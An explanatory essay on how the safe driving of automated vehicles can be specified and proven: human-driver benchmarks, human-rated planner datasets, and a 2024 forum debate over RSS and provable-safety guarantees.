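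The DMV relied on judgement instead of a count when it took its strongest step against Waymo so far. In November 2026 it barred the company from freeways because it considered the cars an "imminent hazard", the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports. The restriction remains until Waymo demonstrates that its cars can handle work zones and emergency vehicles, but the DMV announced no number of kilometres or error rate that would be enough to demonstrate this.

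### The careful and competent driver

Regulators can avoid listing every duty by comparing the vehicle with a good human driver. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads will become safer overall. The government collected evidence for the principles in summer 2025 and planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

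This standard covers situations that nobody has listed. An assessor can ask what a careful and competent driver would have done at a traffic light that was out, and few people would say she should have waited there for an hour. The standard is also higher than the human average, because crash statistics include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. British law also covers courtesy, since driving without reasonable consideration for others is an offence if it inconveniences them. But the comparison in the 2024 act is about safety, so a car that is safe but annoyingly slow might still pass.

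The "careful and competent" standard does not give the repeatable verdicts that a formal rule does. Two assessors can watch the same recording and disagree about whether a careful driver would have pulled out, and no calculation will settle it. A developer cannot put "careful and competent" into a planner either. She has to guess which gaps and speeds an assessor will accept, so she still has to choose the numbers that the general standard seemed to make unnecessary.

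UN Regulation No. 157 uses a model of a competent human driver to set a precise standard for automated systems. In its guidance on cut-ins, this driver notices the other car moving sideways, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then reaches full braking of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) 0.6 seconds later. The automated system should avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided.

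Suppose the model's careful driver is travelling at 60 km/h and a car moves in front of her at 40 km/h. The gap closes at 5.6 m/s, so it shrinks by 6.4 metres before she starts to brake. It shrinks by another 2.9 metres while the brakes reach full strength and 0.7 metres before the speeds are equal. She avoids a collision if the gap was more than about 10 metres when the other car's movement became noticeable. This calculation gives the same result every time, but the model covers only three events: a cut-in, a lead vehicle that brakes, and a lead vehicle that moves out of the lane to reveal something slower ahead. It does not cover how to drive near a school bus, for example. The amended regulation also includes a second model, of a driver who anticipates the danger and starts to brake lightly earlier, so the result can depend on which model is used.

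A model of a human driver usually starts from the situation just before the danger appeared, so comparing a car with it tests the car's reaction but not its caution beforehand. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver in its model would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car reacted better than an attentive person would have. But the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, and a careful driver who saw children and parked cars outside a school might have been going more slowly.

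### Testing rules against human ratings

Researchers can also test whether formal rules predict people's judgements of driving. Helou and colleagues did this in *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), using 92 traffic scenarios with several ways of driving through each. Annotators chose the better of two drives. Experts had written 14 driving rules, and every drive received a violation score for each rule.

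Helou and colleagues then tried to predict the annotators' choices from these scores. They used a rulebook, whose rules experts had ranked without using the data, and statistical models trained on the choices, such as decision trees and logistic regression. The trained models predicted the choices with high accuracy from the 14 scores alone. The rulebook was somewhat less accurate, but its predictions are much easier to explain, because each one depends only on the highest-ranked rule on which the two drives differ. The data also suggested improvements to the rules and some possible new ones, which may be the most useful result for someone writing a specification.

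High accuracy in such a study is encouraging but does not prove that the 14 rules cover good driving. The scenarios came from a limited set of conditions, and the study can reveal a missing rule only if annotators' preference in some scenario depends on it. A low score may come from disagreement among annotators as well as from the rules. If seven out of ten annotators prefer the first of two drives, no rulebook can match more than 70 per cent of their answers for that pair.

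*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings to score planners directly, without any rules. The dataset, published by Waymo, contains 4,021 segments of recorded driving, about 12 hours in total, chosen because they show situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of everyday driving. Human raters scored possible paths through these situations, and a planner earns a high score if its path is close to one that the raters scored highly.

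Ratings reward courtesy and good sense even where nobody could have written the rule, but a low score comes without an explanation. Each new situation also needs new ratings, whereas a formula applies to any trace. The other road users in a recording do not react to the planner's path, so the planner gets no credit for a move that would have led another driver to let it in.

Ratings of following distance have the same weakness as thresholds learned from recorded traffic, because people who usually follow too closely may well rate a two-second gap as timid. Their ratings are good evidence about comfort and courtesy, but not about the risk of rear-end collisions, which most of them have never experienced.

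### The dispute over provable safety

If rules cover only part of good driving, a proof that a car keeps them may seem to be worth little. This was the subject of a dispute in 2024 on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI safety. David Manheim argued there that self-driving cars show how provable safety can be practical for machines in the physical world. He proposed to combine several kinds of assurance:

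- a core operating system that is proven free of certain software faults
- sensors with measured failure rates
- RSS as the definition of safe driving
- a small, proven program that blocks any output of the neural network that would violate RSS.

The proposal is an example of the approach that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) advocates for AI systems in general. Each system would carry a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee requires three components, and the following-distance rule has all of them.

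| Component | What it does | In the following-distance proof |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings | Equations of motion, limits on braking, length of the control cycle |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The two vehicles never touch |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification in the world model | A theorem prover |

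A commenter replied to Manheim that RSS was nowhere near a formalisation of safe driving. He said it ignored pedestrians and most of what happens on a road, and that a car could follow it and still crash because the road was slippery or the software had misread the layout. He was wrong about pedestrians, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require a car to be able to stop at least 50 centimetres short of a pedestrian who has priority. But their guarantee assumes that pedestrians also behave reasonably, as the commenter later pointed out.

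The objection about the slippery road was right. Manheim had written that if everyone followed the rules, cars would *have* accidents only when their sensors were wrong. He changed this to *cause* accidents and added exceptions, such as pedestrians who jump out in front of a car. Even the corrected sentence is too strong. A car with weaker brakes than the proof assumes can run into a lead vehicle that behaved perfectly, even if every sensor is working. Manheim answered that ordinary reliability engineering deals with brakes and road surfaces. That is reasonable, but the result then combines a proof about the controller with an estimate about everything else. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich suggested calling this "provable safety modulo assumptions", and Manheim put the phrase in his title.

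The robotaxi cases are a fair test of the wider disagreement. A car could make an illegal U-turn on an empty road, wait at a dark traffic signal for an hour or block an ambulance without violating RSS. The commenter is therefore clearly right that RSS is an incomplete description of safe driving in general. Manheim claimed only that a car can be prevented from causing collisions, which the U-turn and the blackout do not contradict.

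His narrower claim depends on what "cause" means, and other commenters pressed him on this. If a car slides on oil, one could blame the car, the lorry that spilled the oil or the city that failed to clean it up. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same problem. They suggest a specification under which an AI system never causes harm, but concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise. RSS avoids this problem by blaming whoever broke a rule. This makes the guarantee provable but also partly true by definition, because a collision outside the assumptions counts as somebody else's fault or nobody's.

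On a motorway, a small proven program can supervise a neural network without making the car drive badly, because the proven condition for accelerating leaves the car free to drive almost normally. Another commenter doubted that such a program could work, arguing that it would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or allow actions that nobody had proven safe.

The objection is much stronger on a street lined with parked cars. If the program must guarantee that the car never hits a child who steps out 3 metres ahead, then with the same half-second reaction and braking of 8 m/s² as before, the car can travel at no more than 4 m/s (14 km/h). If the child might appear 1 metre ahead, the limit is 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace. A city could choose that limit outside a school at half past eight, but hardly anyone would use a car that kept to it on every residential street at all hours.

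Dietterich objected that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a perception system can't reliably recognise everything it has never seen before. Manheim agreed in general but denied that this affected the narrow case of cars that do not cause accidents. The work-zone incursions suggest that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and a car that mistakes a closed lane with people working in it for an open one is using an incorrect model of the world. The DMV found that such incursions recurred after Waymo had taken measures to prevent them.

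The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal allows specifications to cover more than avoiding collisions. An engineer could add a rule that the car must enter a junction within two minutes of reaching it, which would rule out a car that never moves. But she could prove that the car will follow this rule only if the world model also includes the assumption that traffic on the main road will leave a gap within that time. Other drivers can obey every traffic law without ever leaving a gap, so a proof that the car will make progress would need to assume some courtesy from them.
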